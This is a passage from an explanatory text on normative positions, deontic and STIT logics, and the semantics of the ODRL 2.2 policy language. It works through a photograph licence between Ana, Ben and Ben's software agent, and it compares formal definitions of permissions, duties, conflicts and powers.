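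When an agent does nothing about the original, the original may be altered anyway or stay as it was. Sergot counts these as two separate acts, while Lindahl treats them as one. This raises the number of positions for one party from 7 to 15. For two parties, it gives eight joint acts and 2⁸ − 1 = 255 positions. With standard deontic logic, this is effectively the finest division possible for one state of affairs, unless one allows acts upon acts, such as preventing somebody from doing something.

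The list grows quickly. For *m* parties and *n* states of affairs, there are *N* = 2^((m+1)n) joint acts and 2^N − 1 positions. With two parties and two states of affairs, such as an altered original and a deleted copy, there are 64 joint acts and about 18 billion billion positions.

The list is exhaustive only for the parties and states of affairs that somebody chose at the start. A drafter who never thought of Ana's letters would not find them among the 255 positions on altering a photograph. Since any analysis can be made finer, Sergot also sees no point in searching for a fixed set of basic types from which all other relations could be built. Here he disagrees with Hohfeld, who had called his eight conceptions the "lowest common denominators" of the law.

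### What clause 4 leaves open between Ana and the agent

The table lists the eight joint acts and compares three readings of "the originals may not be altered". "Open" means the reading neither permits nor forbids the act.

| What happens | The agent must not alter it: O¬E*_g p* | It must not be altered: O¬*p* | The agent must keep it unaltered: OE*_g* ¬*p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and the agent both bring about the alteration | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
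| The agent alone alters it | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Ana alone alters it | Open | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Someone or something else alters it | Open | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Ana and the agent both keep it unaltered | Open | Open | Open |
| The agent alone keeps it unaltered | Open | Open | Open |
| Ana alone keeps it unaltered | Open | Open | Forbidden |
| It stays unaltered and neither has seen to it | Open | Open | Forbidden |
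| Positions left out of 255 | 63 | 15 | 3 |

The middle column is the literal reading, since the clause names nobody. It absurdly forbids everyone to alter the original, including Ana, who owns it. The right-hand column also forbids Ana to alter it, for a less obvious reason. If it ought to be that the agent keeps the picture unaltered, then it ought to be that the picture is unaltered, so a duty that Ana meant for the agent binds her too. Both results come from using a single operator O for what ought to be so, regardless of who is responsible for it.

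The left-hand reading avoids this, but its 63 positions correspond to six questions that clause 4 leaves open. Ana could answer three of them immediately. She may alter her own originals, she may protect them, and they may stay as they are. Each answer roughly halves the number of positions, from 63 to 32, then 16, then 8. The other three questions are whether the agent may protect an original alone, whether it may do so with Ana, and whether it matters if a third party or a failing disk alters one.

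The left-hand reading also forbids changes Ana might want. If she asks the agent to correct the colours of a faded original, and her request counts as bringing about the change together with the agent, clause 4 as encoded forbids it. Adding a permission for the joint act would contradict the rule that the agent must not alter the picture, because in standard deontic logic a permission to do two things together implies a permission for each of them. To fix this, the clause can forbid only the changes the agent makes without her: O¬(E*_g p* ∧ ¬E*_a p*). This leaves 127 positions.

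Sergot found the same mistake in Lindahl's own work. Lindahl described a man called John who may neither bring about nor prevent the painting of his neighbour's house, since it is none of his business. But surely John may help if he and his neighbour paint it together, and then he is permitted to bring it about. Ana's request could instead be treated as a waiver, which changes the rule for that picture. A lawyer would probably see it that way, but a waiver requires a power to waive, and normative positions cannot express powers.

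### Norman-G and the car park

Nobody could read through 18 billion billion positions. Norman-G, the program that Sergot published in 2001, asks the user questions instead, starting with coarse ones and moving to finer ones. Two rules connect the levels:

- If a coarse act is forbidden, every more specific version of it is forbidden too, and the program asks nothing further about it.
- If a coarse act is permitted, at least one specific version must be permitted, and the program asks which.

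The check at each step is simple enough that the program needs no general theorem prover. If a user skips a question, the program returns a short list of positions instead of one.

Sergot's worked example is a university car park. One administrator may park there and has two cars. A second administrator is in disgrace, and the authorities have banned him and his one car. The other two people are a passer-by and a gatekeeper who controls the entrance. Four people and three cars give 2¹⁵ = 32,768 joint acts, and the number of positions has 9,865 digits.

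Sergot first enters the obvious facts, that the banned car must not be parked there and that each of the other two may be parked or not. He then sets the passer-by and the gatekeeper aside and splits what remains into two smaller problems, one about the permitted administrator's cars and one about the banned car. For the banned car, the ban alone reduces the eight joint acts to four, which reduces the 255 positions to 15.

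Some of the questions are worth asking. One is whether both of the administrator's cars may be in the car park at the same time. The stated rules do not settle this, so a designer would have to check with the authorities. Another is whether the administrator may see to it that the banned man's car is not parked there, which Sergot calls "far from clear".

About a dozen questions settle the two smaller problems, and only about a dozen more settle the combined problem for the two administrators, even though it has 512 joint acts. Most positions would need more questions than this. If each question takes a yes or a no, 24 answers can distinguish at most about 17 million positions, a negligible share of the total. The program finishes quickly when a few broad answers settle most of the acts, but it would take much longer on a licence with many exceptions for particular combinations.

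Sergot and Richards (2001) used the car park example to ask how practical the theory is for three jobs: formalising existing regulations, designing new ones, and refining the specification of a computer system. Sergot had earlier worked with the logician Andrew Jones on a real case of the third job, which began with a vague statement of who should have access to patient records in a hospital database. The car park example is invented, and the people who developed the theory answered the questions themselves. A drafter new to the theory would find some of the questions hard, because they contain the agency operator, whose meaning is not fixed.

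In many rule languages, a rule concludes that an act is permitted, obligatory or prohibited if certain conditions hold. Sergot proposes rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then this normative position", where the designer picks the positions from a list as detailed as the application needs.

### What "sees to it" means

The method assumes nothing about agency beyond the two principles that nearly all versions of the operator share. This makes it general, but leaves the user to interpret the formulas. E*_g p* may be true because the agent opened the file and edited it, or because it brought about the alteration in another way or by accident. Accounts of agency differ on whether an agent that triggers a faulty backup routine has altered the original.

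The choice of logic also determines which combinations are consistent. In STIT logics, an influential family named after "sees to it that", each party's choices are independent, so one party cannot see to it that another party sees to something. "Ben sees to it that the agent sees to it that the original is altered" is therefore always false. Describing Ben as acting through the agent requires a different logic or other terms for the relation.

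Where the logic allows such nesting, it can express control, such as whether the gatekeeper is permitted to see to it that the banned man does not see to it that his car is parked. Sergot and Richards included such control among three extensions of the theory. For two parties and one state of affairs, the version they studied has 16 joint acts and 65,535 positions. In a STIT logic, some of those acts are impossible, which leaves 12 acts and 4,095 positions. Sergot doubts that this is worth the trouble, since readers struggle to decide what the formulas mean and the precision may be "simply unusable in practice".

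Another of the three extensions distinguishes bringing about something new from sustaining what is already the case. The basic theory does not distinguish a gatekeeper who stops a banned car at the entrance from one who tows it away, because both see to it that the car is not parked. Sergot proposes a notation that marks what is true at the beginning of an act (0:) and at the end (1:). If *q* means that the banned car is parked and E is the gatekeeper's operator, a gatekeeper who may stop cars but not tow them has the permission P(0:¬*q* ∧ E1:¬*q*) but not P(0:*q* ∧ E1:¬*q*).

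The same distinction applies to the photographs. When an agent blocks a change to an original, the file is unaltered before and after. When it replaces a changed original with an old copy, the file is altered before and unaltered after, and if Ana made the change, the agent has destroyed her work. Permission to "keep originals unaltered" covers both actions unless the encoding includes time.

Conditions raise a related difficulty. If Alice may park only when it is raining, must it rain when she starts to park, when she finishes, or throughout? Sergot thinks the start is the most natural choice, but adopting it would require far-reaching changes to the logic of action. Similarly, it is unclear whether clause 1 of the licence covers a batch of copies that the agent starts at ten to midnight on 31 March 2027 and finishes after midnight.

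### To whom the duty is owed, and who can change it

None of the 255 positions records that the agent's duty not to alter the photographs is owed to Ana. If a museum had lent her the originals and imposed the same duty, the formula would be the same. Lindahl argued that Kanger's list is a typology of duties, not of rights as Kanger intended.

Sergot describes two ways of identifying the person to whom a duty is owed. The first treats this person as the claimant, so Ben owes the duty to Ana if she has the power to take legal action when he breaks it. But people can also sue when nobody owes them anything, so the definition would need to say that Ana can sue with some prospect of success, and Sergot does not see how to formalise that. The second treats the person as the beneficiary. Logicians can attach Ana's name to the operator O, but this does not explain what makes her the beneficiary.

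He finds more promise in Lindahl's definition through wronging. With a few further principles, it has the useful consequence for licences that if *x* owes *y* a duty to see to it that something is so, then *y* owes *x* a duty not to see to it that it is not so. This relies on the principle that if someone brings it about that another party wrongs her, she wrongs that party. Suppose Ben must delete a working copy within 30 days, but Ana locks the folder and the copy survives. Ben has wronged Ana, but because she brought this about, she has also wronged him. Clause 3 therefore implies a duty for Ana that isn't written in the licence. Clause 1 implies no such duty, because it gives Ben only a liberty.

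Combined with the usual assumption that people can always avoid wrongdoing, the definition makes conflicting duties impossible, even when they are owed to different people. If a tax law required Ben to keep every working copy for a year, his duty to the state would conflict with his duty to Ana to delete them. In the logic, this would be a contradiction in the rules, so it could not describe Ben's predicament.

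The list of positions does not include powers. Kanger called one of his types "power", but he meant only that a party may bring something about. Under clause 5 Ben may authorise a printing firm, and under clause 6 Ana may end the licence. Either act would change somebody's position, and a list of positions at one moment cannot represent the power to make that change. Jones and Sergot treated institutional power separately, as a matter of which acts count as changing the rules.

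### Agency logics with time

Recent work tries to bring time and power into the same logic as duties. In *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, Rong and Ding (2025) describe the world as a set of possible histories, each a sequence of numbered moments. At every moment, each party has a set of available actions, at least one of which is allowed. A party sees to it that a statement is true when the party's action rules out every history in which the statement is false. The logic has operators for "at the next moment" (X) and "until", and a separate duty operator for each party.

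They approximate a power as ◇[*a*]Xφ, which means that party *a* has an available action that guarantees φ at the next moment, where φ is a statement about duties. In their example, someone who has been offered a phone for sale can accept, after which she owes the price and the seller owes her the phone. The change takes effect at the next moment because, in this logic, nobody can alter what the duties are now.

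Hohfeld would have objected to this formula, as Rong and Ding acknowledge, because it requires that *a* be physically able to act. If Ana were unconscious she would lose her power to end the licence, the same problem that Allen's definition has. They therefore suggest a conditional version: however things develop, whenever *a* does a certain act, the duties change at the next moment. With one moment for each day, clause 6 becomes:

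□G([*a*]*n* → X⁷G O*_b*[*b*]¬*c*)

Here *n* means that Ana gives notice, *c* means that Ben copies, G means "now and at every later moment", and X⁷ means seven steps forward. The formula means that whenever Ana gives notice, Ben has a duty not to copy from the seventh day on. A program can count the seven days here, whereas the Legal Relations Language left the words "seven days pass" in English.

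Both formulas can be true when a person has no power. The operator [*a*] also holds for anything already inevitable. If nobody can extend the licence on 31 March 2027, it is certain that Ben will have a duty the next day not to copy. By the first formula, Ana, Ben and any stranger then all have the power to create that duty. Adding the condition that the change is not already certain removes this case. The conditional formula is true of any act that *a* can never perform.

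Separate duty operators fix one fault in the analysis of clause 4, because a duty on the agent to keep the original unaltered no longer puts a duty on Ana. However, the logic then cannot express a duty that falls on two parties jointly, such as the duty in clause 3 if it is read to mean that either Ana or the agent must delete the copy. Rong and Ding think the law should not need such duties, but that seems doubtful, since contracts often bind two people to one result and let them decide who does the work.

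The independence of choices also shortens Sergot's list. If Ana has an action that guarantees an altered photograph, the agent cannot at the same time have one that guarantees an unaltered photograph, because if both acted, the photograph would have to be both altered and unaltered. Of Lindahl's 35 pairs, 14 permit the two parties to guarantee opposite outcomes, so 21 remain. Whether removing those 14 is right for a file store depends on how the store handles two commands that arrive together. If the later command overrides the earlier one, neither party can guarantee the outcome by acting first.

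Rong and Ding do not name the person to whom a duty is owed either. They considered an operator that names both the party with the duty and the party wronged by a breach, but left it out because they had no principles for combining several such duties into what a party ought to do all things considered.

Their main result is a set of axioms and rules that prove all and only the formulas that are always true in this logic. Their proof method also shows that the logic is decidable, meaning that a program can determine in finite time whether any given formula is always true. Sergot's method needs only a test for contradictions, so one could in principle use it with this logic to list positions that include deadlines. It might be very slow. Rong and Ding cite a result for a related temporal STIT logic in which the worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.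 The list of positions also grows doubly exponentially with the number of parties.

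## Writing permissions, prohibitions and duties in ODRL

With ODRL, an owner can publish rules as a file that other people's programs read and apply. In February 2018, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) made version 2.2 a Recommendation, its term for an endorsed web standard. ODRL began as a language for digital rights management, the technical control of copies of music and films. People now also use it for data licences, privacy policies, access control and European data spaces, where organisations exchange datasets on agreed terms.

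The format of ODRL files is more settled than their meaning, which the standard explains in English. Programmers therefore have to choose between readings, much as MINT's users did, but they have no questionnaire to show them the choices.

### The parts of a policy

W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) builds policies from a few kinds of object:

- A **policy** is a group of one or more rules.
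- A **rule** is a Permission, a Prohibition or a Duty.
- An **asset** is anything identifiable that a rule is about, such as a photograph, a service or a whole collection.
- A **party** is a person, group, organisation or agent. The assigner issues a rule and the assignee receives it.
- An **action** is an operation on an asset. Every action belongs under either `use` or `transfer`, and a Permission for a broad action extends to the narrower ones inside it.
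- A **constraint** compares two values, such as the date of an act and a deadline, and attaches a condition to a rule.
- A **refinement** is the same kind of comparison attached to an action or a collection, where it narrows what the rule is about. "Until March" is a constraint on a permission to print, and "at no more than 1,200 dots per inch" is a refinement of printing.

W3C defines a Permission as "the ability to exercise an Action over an Asset" and a Prohibition as the inability to do so. This wording is unfortunate because Ben's agent may well be able to alter a photograph that it has a duty not to alter. In Hohfeld's terms, a Permission gives the assignee a liberty.

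Policy types also differ in whether they grant anything. A Set is any combination of rules and, according to W3C's *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2* (2018), grants no privileges to anyone. An Offer names an assigner and proposes terms, but grants nothing, even when it names an assignee. An Agreement names both parties and grants the terms. If Ana published her terms as an Offer and Ben's agent relied on them to start copying, the agent would be copying without a licence.

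### One Duty class with four uses

An ODRL Duty is an obligation to perform an action, and its effect depends on the property that attaches it to the rest of the policy.

| Property | Attached to | When the Duty applies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| `obligation` | The policy | In its own right | Ben deletes the working copies |
| `duty` | A Permission | Before anyone can use the permission | Ben pays 10 euros before copying |
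| `consequence` | An obligation or a `duty` | After someone fails to fulfil it | Ben deletes late, so he also owes Ana a fee |
| `remedy` | A Prohibition | After someone breaks it | The agent alters an original and has to restore it |

The last two examples are not in the licence. A consequence adds to the original Duty rather than replacing it, so Ben would have to delete the copies and pay the fee. If the deadline has passed, he can no longer delete them on time, and W3C asks programmers to provide a way to relax the original condition. ODRL does not allow a consequence to have its own consequence.

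In *Improving ODRL 2.2*, Cimmino and Fornara criticise the use of one class for both obligations and preconditions. Someone who doesn't fulfil an obligation has done wrong, while someone who doesn't fulfil a precondition just doesn't get the permission. If payment is a precondition for copying, for example, a person who never pays and never copies has done nothing wrong. The W3C ODRL Community Group, which is drafting a formal semantics, calls the precondition a "Condition" and remarks that a separate class for obligations would be better.

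If Ana attaches the payment in clause 2 with `duty`, it is a condition of Ben's liberty to copy. If she attaches it with `obligation`, Ben owes 10 euros whether or not he copies anything. Neither matches the reading in which copying without paying is lawful but creates a debt, because no act can trigger an ODRL obligation.

### The photograph licence in JSON-LD

JSON-LD is a version of the JSON data format in which short words stand for web identifiers. This file encodes clauses 1 to 4. Identifiers beginning with `urn:example:` are invented.

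```json
{
  "@context": "http://www.w3.org/ns/odrl.jsonld",
  "@type": "Agreement",
  "uid": "urn:example:licence",
  "profile": "urn:example:photo-terms",
  "assigner": "urn:example:ana",
  "assignee": "urn:example:ben",
  "permission": [{
    "target": "urn:example:photographs",
    "action": "reproduce",
    "constraint": [
      { "leftOperand": "dateTime", "operator": "lt",
        "rightOperand": { "@value": "2027-04-01T00:00:00Z", "@type": "xsd:dateTime" } },
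      { "leftOperand": "purpose", "operator": "eq",
        "rightOperand": { "@id": "urn:example:book" } }
    ],
    "duty": [{
      "action": [{
        "rdf:value": { "@id": "odrl:compensate" },
        "refinement": [
          { "unit": "urn:example:euro",
            "rightOperand": { "@type": "xsd:decimal", "@value": "10.00" },
            "operator": "eq", "leftOperand": "payAmount" }
        ]
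      }]
    }]
  }],
  "obligation": [{
    "target": "urn:example:working-copies",
    "action": [{
      "rdf:value": { "@id": "odrl:delete" },
      "refinement": [
        { "leftOperand": "dateTime", "operator": "lt",
          "rightOperand": { "@value": "2027-05-01T00:00:00Z", "@type": "xsd:dateTime" } }
      ]
    }]
  }],
  "prohibition": [{
    "target": "urn:example:photographs",
    "action": "modify"
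  }]
}
```

In the opening lines, `@context` points to the file that maps each short word to an ODRL term, `@type` makes the policy an Agreement, and `uid` identifies it. The `profile` line is compulsory because the policy uses terms outside ODRL's core, whose only actions are `use` and `transfer`. A profile is an extra vocabulary, and this one would adopt `reproduce`, `payAmount` and the other terms from W3C's optional list. A program that does not recognise the profile must stop processing the policy.

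`assigner` and `assignee` apply to every rule in the file. Ben is the assignee because he holds the liberty. A program compares the party in a request with the assignee, so the agent's acts match only if the store logs them under Ben's name rather than the agent's own identifier.

The Permission for clause 1 covers copying (`reproduce`) any photograph in the collection, and the store's catalogue must record which photographs belong to it. The first constraint requires copies to be made before 00:00 UTC on 1 April 2027. One of W3C's examples uses "on or before" and a date with no time, but a program that reads such a date as midnight at the start of the day would refuse a copy made on the last afternoon. The second constraint allows copying only for one book.

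In clause 2, the Duty requires the action `compensate`, and the refinement sets the amount at exactly 10 euros. `rdf:value` names the action when a refinement is attached to it. The Duty names no parties, so it takes them from the Permission, which makes Ben the payer.

**Clause 3.** The target is the folder of working copies, because W3C defines `delete` as removing all copies of the asset. If the target were the photographs, Ben might have to delete Ana's originals. The refinement requires deletion by 30 April 2027, which is 30 days after the last day for copying. This is looser than clause 3, as explained below.

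**Clause 4.** `modify` means changing an asset's content without creating a new asset, so this rule protects the originals but leaves the agent free to crop a working copy. Because Ben is the assignee, the rule does not stop Ana from editing her own pictures. The literal reading of clause 4 had the absurd result of stopping her.

For Clause 7, the file has no line about the letters. Ana could add a Prohibition, but that would turn an omission into an express ban, and ODRL 2.2 has no other way to state what should happen.

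### Twelve copies for 10 euros or for 120

Bonatti, Fornara and Harth contributed *Some Open Issues Concerning the Semantics of ODRL 2.2* to the W3C workshop on the future of ODRL, held in London on 20 and 21 July 2026. The paper lists seven points on which the standard is unclear or cannot express what people need. The three researchers came across these problems while trying to give the language a mathematical meaning. Their 2025 paper, *Towards a Formal Semantics of the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL 2.2)*, had defined when a trace complies with a policy. A trace is a log arranged as a sequence of states, each with a time and the events that happened then.

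The issue that costs Ana the most money is whether one payment is enough for many acts. Under the 2025 definition it is, because a copy complies if some earlier or simultaneous state contains a payment that fulfils the Duty, and copying does not use the payment up. This suits a website where people register once and then read everything, but not pay-per-view, and ODRL has no property for choosing between the two.

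Suppose the agent makes 12 copies in December 2026, after the payments in the left-hand column.

| Ben's payments | Lawful copies if one payment opens the permission | Lawful copies if each copy needs its own payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One of 10 euros | 12 | 1 |
| Three of 10 euros | 12 | 3 |
| Twelve of 10 euros | 12 | 12 |
| One of 120 euros | 0 | 0 |

Twelve lawful copies therefore cost 10 euros on one reading and 120 on the other. The last row comes from the operator `eq`, which requires a payment of exactly 10 euros. If Ben made a single transfer of 120 euros, he would pay the full price and still have no permission. With `gteq` ("at least"), the transfer would count, but only as one payment.

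Clause 2 says "before each copy", which favours 120 euros, yet all the recent formal definitions come out at 10. In Salas, Pareti and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL*, a log violates a Permission with a Duty when this formula is true:

∃*e* (copy(*e*) ∧ ¬∃*e′* (payment(*e′*) ∧ time(*e′*) ≤ time(*e*)))

The formula means that some copy has no payment at or before its time. After one payment, it is false for every later copy. A pay-per-copy rule would have to compare two counts and require that, at every moment, there have been at least as many payments as copies. In the draft from W3C's group, a Condition is likewise fulfilled as soon as a matching payment exists. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the sources were independent, since Fornara also worked on the draft and Salas and colleagues modelled their events on it. None of them claims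 that ODRL's text rules out the pay-per-copy reading.

Ana can get closer to what she means by writing a separate Permission for each picture, with that picture as the target of its Duty. Each payment must then identify a picture. Without a target, 10 euros that Ben paid Ana for something else would also activate the permission. The price is still per picture, not per copy, since copying twelve pictures costs 120 euros but making twelve copies of one picture costs only 10. According to the draft, it would be useful for payments to refer to the policy or rule they are for.

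Even a pay-per-act rule would not settle what counts as one act. In Bonatti and colleagues' model, an act can involve several assets, so an agent that copied all twelve pictures with one command would owe one payment.

### Duties that come after the act

Ben has to delete a working copy after making it, but W3C describes the Duty of a Permission as a precondition. If Ana attached clause 3 with `duty`, the agent would have to delete a working copy before it could make one. Bonatti and colleagues consider another interpretation, in which Ben only has to agree beforehand to delete the copy later. W3C's text gives this some support, since it requires all Duties to be "agreed to be fulfilled", but the standard does not define what such an agreement is or how a program would detect one.

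The encoding above uses `obligation` instead, which causes other problems. Cimmino and Fornara point out that no act can trigger an obligation in ODRL, and that a drafter cannot set a deadline for one, such as two weeks from receiving a photo to delete it. They consider a `dateTime` refinement inadequate because it is unclear how a program should evaluate it. Even if every program evaluates it as intended, a fixed date does not depend on when each copy was made. Ben should delete a copy made on 1 October 2026 by 31 October, but the file lets him keep it until 30 April 2027, 181 days longer.

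Bonatti and colleagues' formal definitions make the problem worse, because a log complies only if it contains, for every obligation, an act that fulfils it. If Ben never uses the licence to copy anything, the log contains no deletion, so he has broken the licence.

Their definition of a correct access control program also leads to a deadlock. Such a program grants a request exactly when the log, with the requested act added, complies with the policy. Before the first deletion the log does not comply, so the program must refuse the first copy, and without a copy there is nothing to delete. The equation for obligations in Salas and colleagues causes the same deadlock if a store uses it to decide requests.

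The problem arises because a two-valued test counts a pending obligation as broken. The W3C draft avoids this by giving each obligation its own state. In its example, a party owes 500 euros and has not yet paid, so the obligation is active and its state is "not-set". An unfulfilled obligation does not affect whether a Permission is active. The draft still has no way to start a 30-day deadline when the agent makes a copy.

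### Conditions inside a Duty, and who performs it

Clause 3 expresses the deadline as a refinement because a constraint would be ambiguous. W3C's text requires all constraints to be satisfied before a Duty counts as fulfilled, so if Ben deletes the copies on 3 May, he has missed the deadline. But some of W3C's examples seem to use a constraint to determine when the Duty is in force. On that reading, Ben's obligation lapses on 1 May, and he can keep any copies he hasn't deleted by then.

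It is also unclear which act a constraint on a precondition applies to. Suppose Ana wants to charge only for copies made on Sundays, so she adds the constraint "day of the week equals Sunday" to the payment Duty. The W3C draft discusses a similar case, in which playing a song costs five euros on Sundays. The table applies each published definition to the photographs.

| What happens | W3C draft | Bonatti and colleagues (2025); Salas and colleagues | Bonatti and colleagues (workshop) |
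|---|---|---|---|
| Copy on Tuesday, no payment | Permit | Refuse | Refuse |
| Copy on Sunday, no payment | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Copy on Sunday, payment the Wednesday before | Permit | Refuse | Permit |
| Copy on Tuesday, payment the Sunday before | Permit | Permit | Refuse |

The definitions agree only when a copy is made on a Sunday and nobody has paid for it. In the draft, the Duty applies only on Sundays, which is what Ana wants. In the 2025 paper and in Salas and colleagues, the payment itself has to be made on a Sunday. In the workshop paper, the copy has to be made on a Sunday, or the Duty cannot be fulfilled. The workshop paper presents its definition as an informal restatement of the 2025 one, but it applies the constraint to the copying instead of the payment. If the people who formalised the rule could confuse the two readings, ordinary drafters probably will too.

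A similar uncertainty arises when a Duty falls on several parties. Ana might replace Ben as assignee with a collection whose members are Ben and the agent, so that requests in the agent's own name match. The collection must then pay 10 euros, but W3C does not specify whether the two must pay jointly, either can pay for both, or each must pay separately, for a total of 20 euros. Bonatti and colleagues define the Duty as joint, so a payment by Ben alone would not fulfil it. Salas and colleagues require only one of the assignees to act, partly because a program may not have a complete list of the members. The W3C draft lets anyone pay, since a company may pay for its employees. Each choice suits some contracts, but ODRL has no way to select one.

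### Conflicts and gaps

ODRL does have a setting for conflicts, where a Permission and a Prohibition cover the same act. The policy's `conflict` property takes one of three values:

- `perm`: the Permission overrides the Prohibition.
- `prohibit`: the Prohibition overrides the Permission.
- `invalid`: the conflict voids the entire policy. This is the default.

The photograph licence omits the property, which is harmless because copying and altering do not overlap. If Ana had permitted `use` instead of `reproduce`, the Permission would conflict with clause 4, because `use` includes `modify`. The default would then void the whole licence, including the liberty to copy. To make clause 4 an exception, she would need to set the property to `prohibit`.

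The formal definitions do not reproduce this default. Bonatti and colleagues describe `invalid` as generating an error, but their definition of compliance treats it exactly like `prohibit`. Salas and colleagues leave the property out, and in their semantics a Prohibition always overrides a conflicting Permission. Both definitions let Ben keep copying under the generous licence, whereas under W3C's text he has no licence.

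ODRL has no setting for gaps. A request for one of Ana's letters matches no rule, so the 2018 standard gives no verdict. Bonatti and colleagues adopted the closed default as a temporary measure because it is more cautious, and Salas and colleagues also adopted it. With a closed default, clause 4 never changes a verdict, since no Permission covers altering the originals, but it still matters to an auditor who wants to know whether Ana forbade something. Salas and colleagues use separate equations to test for acts without a Permission and acts that match a Prohibition, so a program could report that a copied letter fell in a gap and that an altered photograph broke an express rule.

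Under an open default, this licence's end date and its restriction to a single book would have no effect. If the agent copies a photograph on 2 April 2027, the Permission has expired, but no Prohibition covers copying, so the default permits the act.

Salas and colleagues suggest that a policy can imitate an open default by including a Permission for everything. In their semantics the payment Duty would still apply, but only to copies that match clause 1. Ben would have to pay for copies made in March for the agreed book, but not for copies made in April or for a different book. Under an open default, Ana would need to write her limits as Prohibitions.

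The W3C draft makes the default an optional parameter of the program that evaluates the policy, so Ana's store and Ben's agent could evaluate the same file with different settings and get opposite results for the letters. The draft is also inconsistent, because under its section on Permissions, any request that no active Permission covers is denied. Bonatti and colleagues recommend adding a policy property, perhaps called `default`, with the values `permit`, `prohibit` and `invalid`. This seems better for a licence, because the owner sets the default in the file itself.

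### Which policy governs the payment

A closed default also causes a problem with the payment, because no Permission in Ana's licence covers paying the 10 euros. A program that applied the default literally would treat Ben's required payment as a breach. Bonatti and colleagues avoid this by stipulating that an act that fulfils a Duty automatically complies with the policy that imposes that Duty. Salas and colleagues instead require the policy to permit the payment as well. They object that when several acts fulfil the same obligation, the automatic rule does not settle whether all of them are permitted or only one.

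Neither solution accounts for the bank's own rules. Suppose Ben's bank lets the agent spend 100 euros a month, and Ana charges for each copy. The first ten payments satisfy both policies. The eleventh complies with Ana's licence but infringes the bank's policy. ODRL has no guideline on how the two interact, so the agent would have to stop after ten copies or find out in some other way which policy takes precedence.

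ODRL also does not define a policy's scope, meaning the acts that the policy applies to. The 2025 definition tests every act in the log, so if the agent also answered an email, that counts as a breach because no rule in the photograph licence permits it. In practice the store would log only acts on Ana's assets, but then the log might omit the payment, which happens at the bank.

### How the formal semantics compare

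Attempts to define ODRL mathematically go back to version 1.1. As Salas and colleagues recount, Riccardo Pucella and Vicky Weissman defined when a permission or prohibition follows from a set of ODRL statements. Their *A Formal Foundation for ODRL* (2006) proves that deciding this is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. It also identifies a restricted part of the language for which a fast method exists. These results do not carry over directly to version 2.2, which has a different structure, and the newer definitions mostly concern whether a log of events complies with a policy.

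| Semantics | ODRL version | What a program can determine | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pucella and Weissman | 1.1 | Whether a permission or prohibition follows from a set of statements | The 2.2 model |
| Bonatti and colleagues | 2.2 | Whether a log complies, or would comply after a requested act | Operands that depend on history, such as `count`; consequences appear only in outline |
| Salas and colleagues | 2.2 | Whether a log violates a policy | The `conflict` property |
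| W3C draft | 2.2 | Whether rules are active, and whether an act is permitted | The evaluation report |

Bonatti and colleagues show why a shared definition is useful. If one program decides requests, another audits logs, and both are correct by that definition, the audit never overturns a decision the first program made. Without the shared definition, programmers would have to prove this separately for every pair of programs.

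Salas and colleagues' version is easier to use in practice. They translate a policy into a query, so a database can find violations in a log using standard query languages. They also use their semantics to compare two policies automatically.

The W3C draft describes the intended behaviour in English with worked cases, so it is less exact than the other two, but it gives the most sensible results for Sunday fees and pending obligations.

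### The state of ODRL 3

Version 2.2 is still the version these papers try to fix, and Bonatti and colleagues ask for the fixes in "an upcoming version". Apart from the `default` property and a notion of scope, they mostly ask W3C to choose between readings or let drafters choose.

Cimmino and Fornara had already made six proposals for ODRL 3.0. The most relevant to the photograph licence is support for more types of policy, such as obligations triggered by an event. The others are precise definitions for terms such as `dateTime`, a standard way to represent the state of the world, a status for policies, evaluation rules in the query language SPARQL, and templates with variables. The proposals are theoretical, and Cimmino and Fornara do not implement all of them. They acknowledge that more precise definitions would make policies longer and harder to write.

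The draft semantics could settle some of the issues sooner, but it cannot change the standard. By its own terms it is subordinate to the 2018 documents, so it cannot turn a precondition into a Duty that falls later. It is also unfinished. Its section on the evaluation report, the output that every program should produce, contains only the words "Pending to be written". According to Salas and colleagues, one existing evaluator based on the draft is incomplete because the draft is unfinished.

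In the meantime, Ana can define the missing terms in her own profile, such as a fee for each copy and a deadline that runs from when the copy is made. The profile would fix their meaning for human readers. But a program must stop when it does not recognise a profile, so only software written for Ana's terms could evaluate her licence.

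## Writing powers: who may grant, delegate and revoke

Ana's ODRL file covers clauses 1 to 4 of the photograph licence. It omits clause 5, under which Ben may authorise one printing firm to copy the photographs, and clause 6, under which Ana may end the licence on seven days' notice. Both clauses concern acts that change legal positions, so a program has to work out whether the person was permitted to act and whether the act took effect.

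Suppose Ben authorises one printing firm, Falk, and then a second, Roth. A language that has only permissions and prohibitions can record that he was not permitted to write to Roth, but that record does not settle whether Roth may now copy Ana's photographs. Clause 6 raises the same difficulty. If Ana writes on Monday that the licence ends on Monday, Ben's agent must determine whether to stop at once, in a week or not at all.

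### Being allowed and being enabled

In *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich call permission "being allowed" and power "being enabled". They illustrate power without permission with an example from canon law. A priest who leaves the priesthood keeps his sacramental powers but is no longer allowed to use them, so a sacrament he performs can take effect even though it breaks a rule. Conversely, people may be permitted to smoke, but smoking exercises no institutional power.

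Most software treats permission and power as the same thing. Sileno and colleagues cite the command that grants privileges in a MySQL database, the Permit result in XACML and the `allow` setting of the Apache web server. This is usually harmless inside a computer, because a refused command has no effect. Ben's letter to Roth is different because no program checks it before he posts it. Sileno's slides *Disentangling deontic positions and abilities* (2020) compare three kinds of rule system. In this comparison, access control has permission and prohibition, deontic logic adds obligation, and only Hohfeld's framework also has power.

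Sileno and his co-authors also ask why institutions grant powers. They model an institution as a single agent whose desires are its duties and prohibitions and whose abilities are the powers it allocates. Under one of their rules, if the institution wants an outcome that nobody can yet produce, and someone can create the missing ability, the institution should want that person to do so. In a test, they gave their program two facts: a woman was free to marry or not, and an authority could give her the power to marry. The program derived that the authority should give her that power.

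The same reasoning supports reading "may" in clause 5 as a power, because Ben's letter would be useless to a firm if he had only a liberty to write it. But the model is too crude to interpret licences by itself. When the woman and a second person could both bring about her marriage, the program correctly barred the second person but wrongly barred her too. The model also does not represent time, so it could not handle Ana's seven days.

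### Acts that count as other acts

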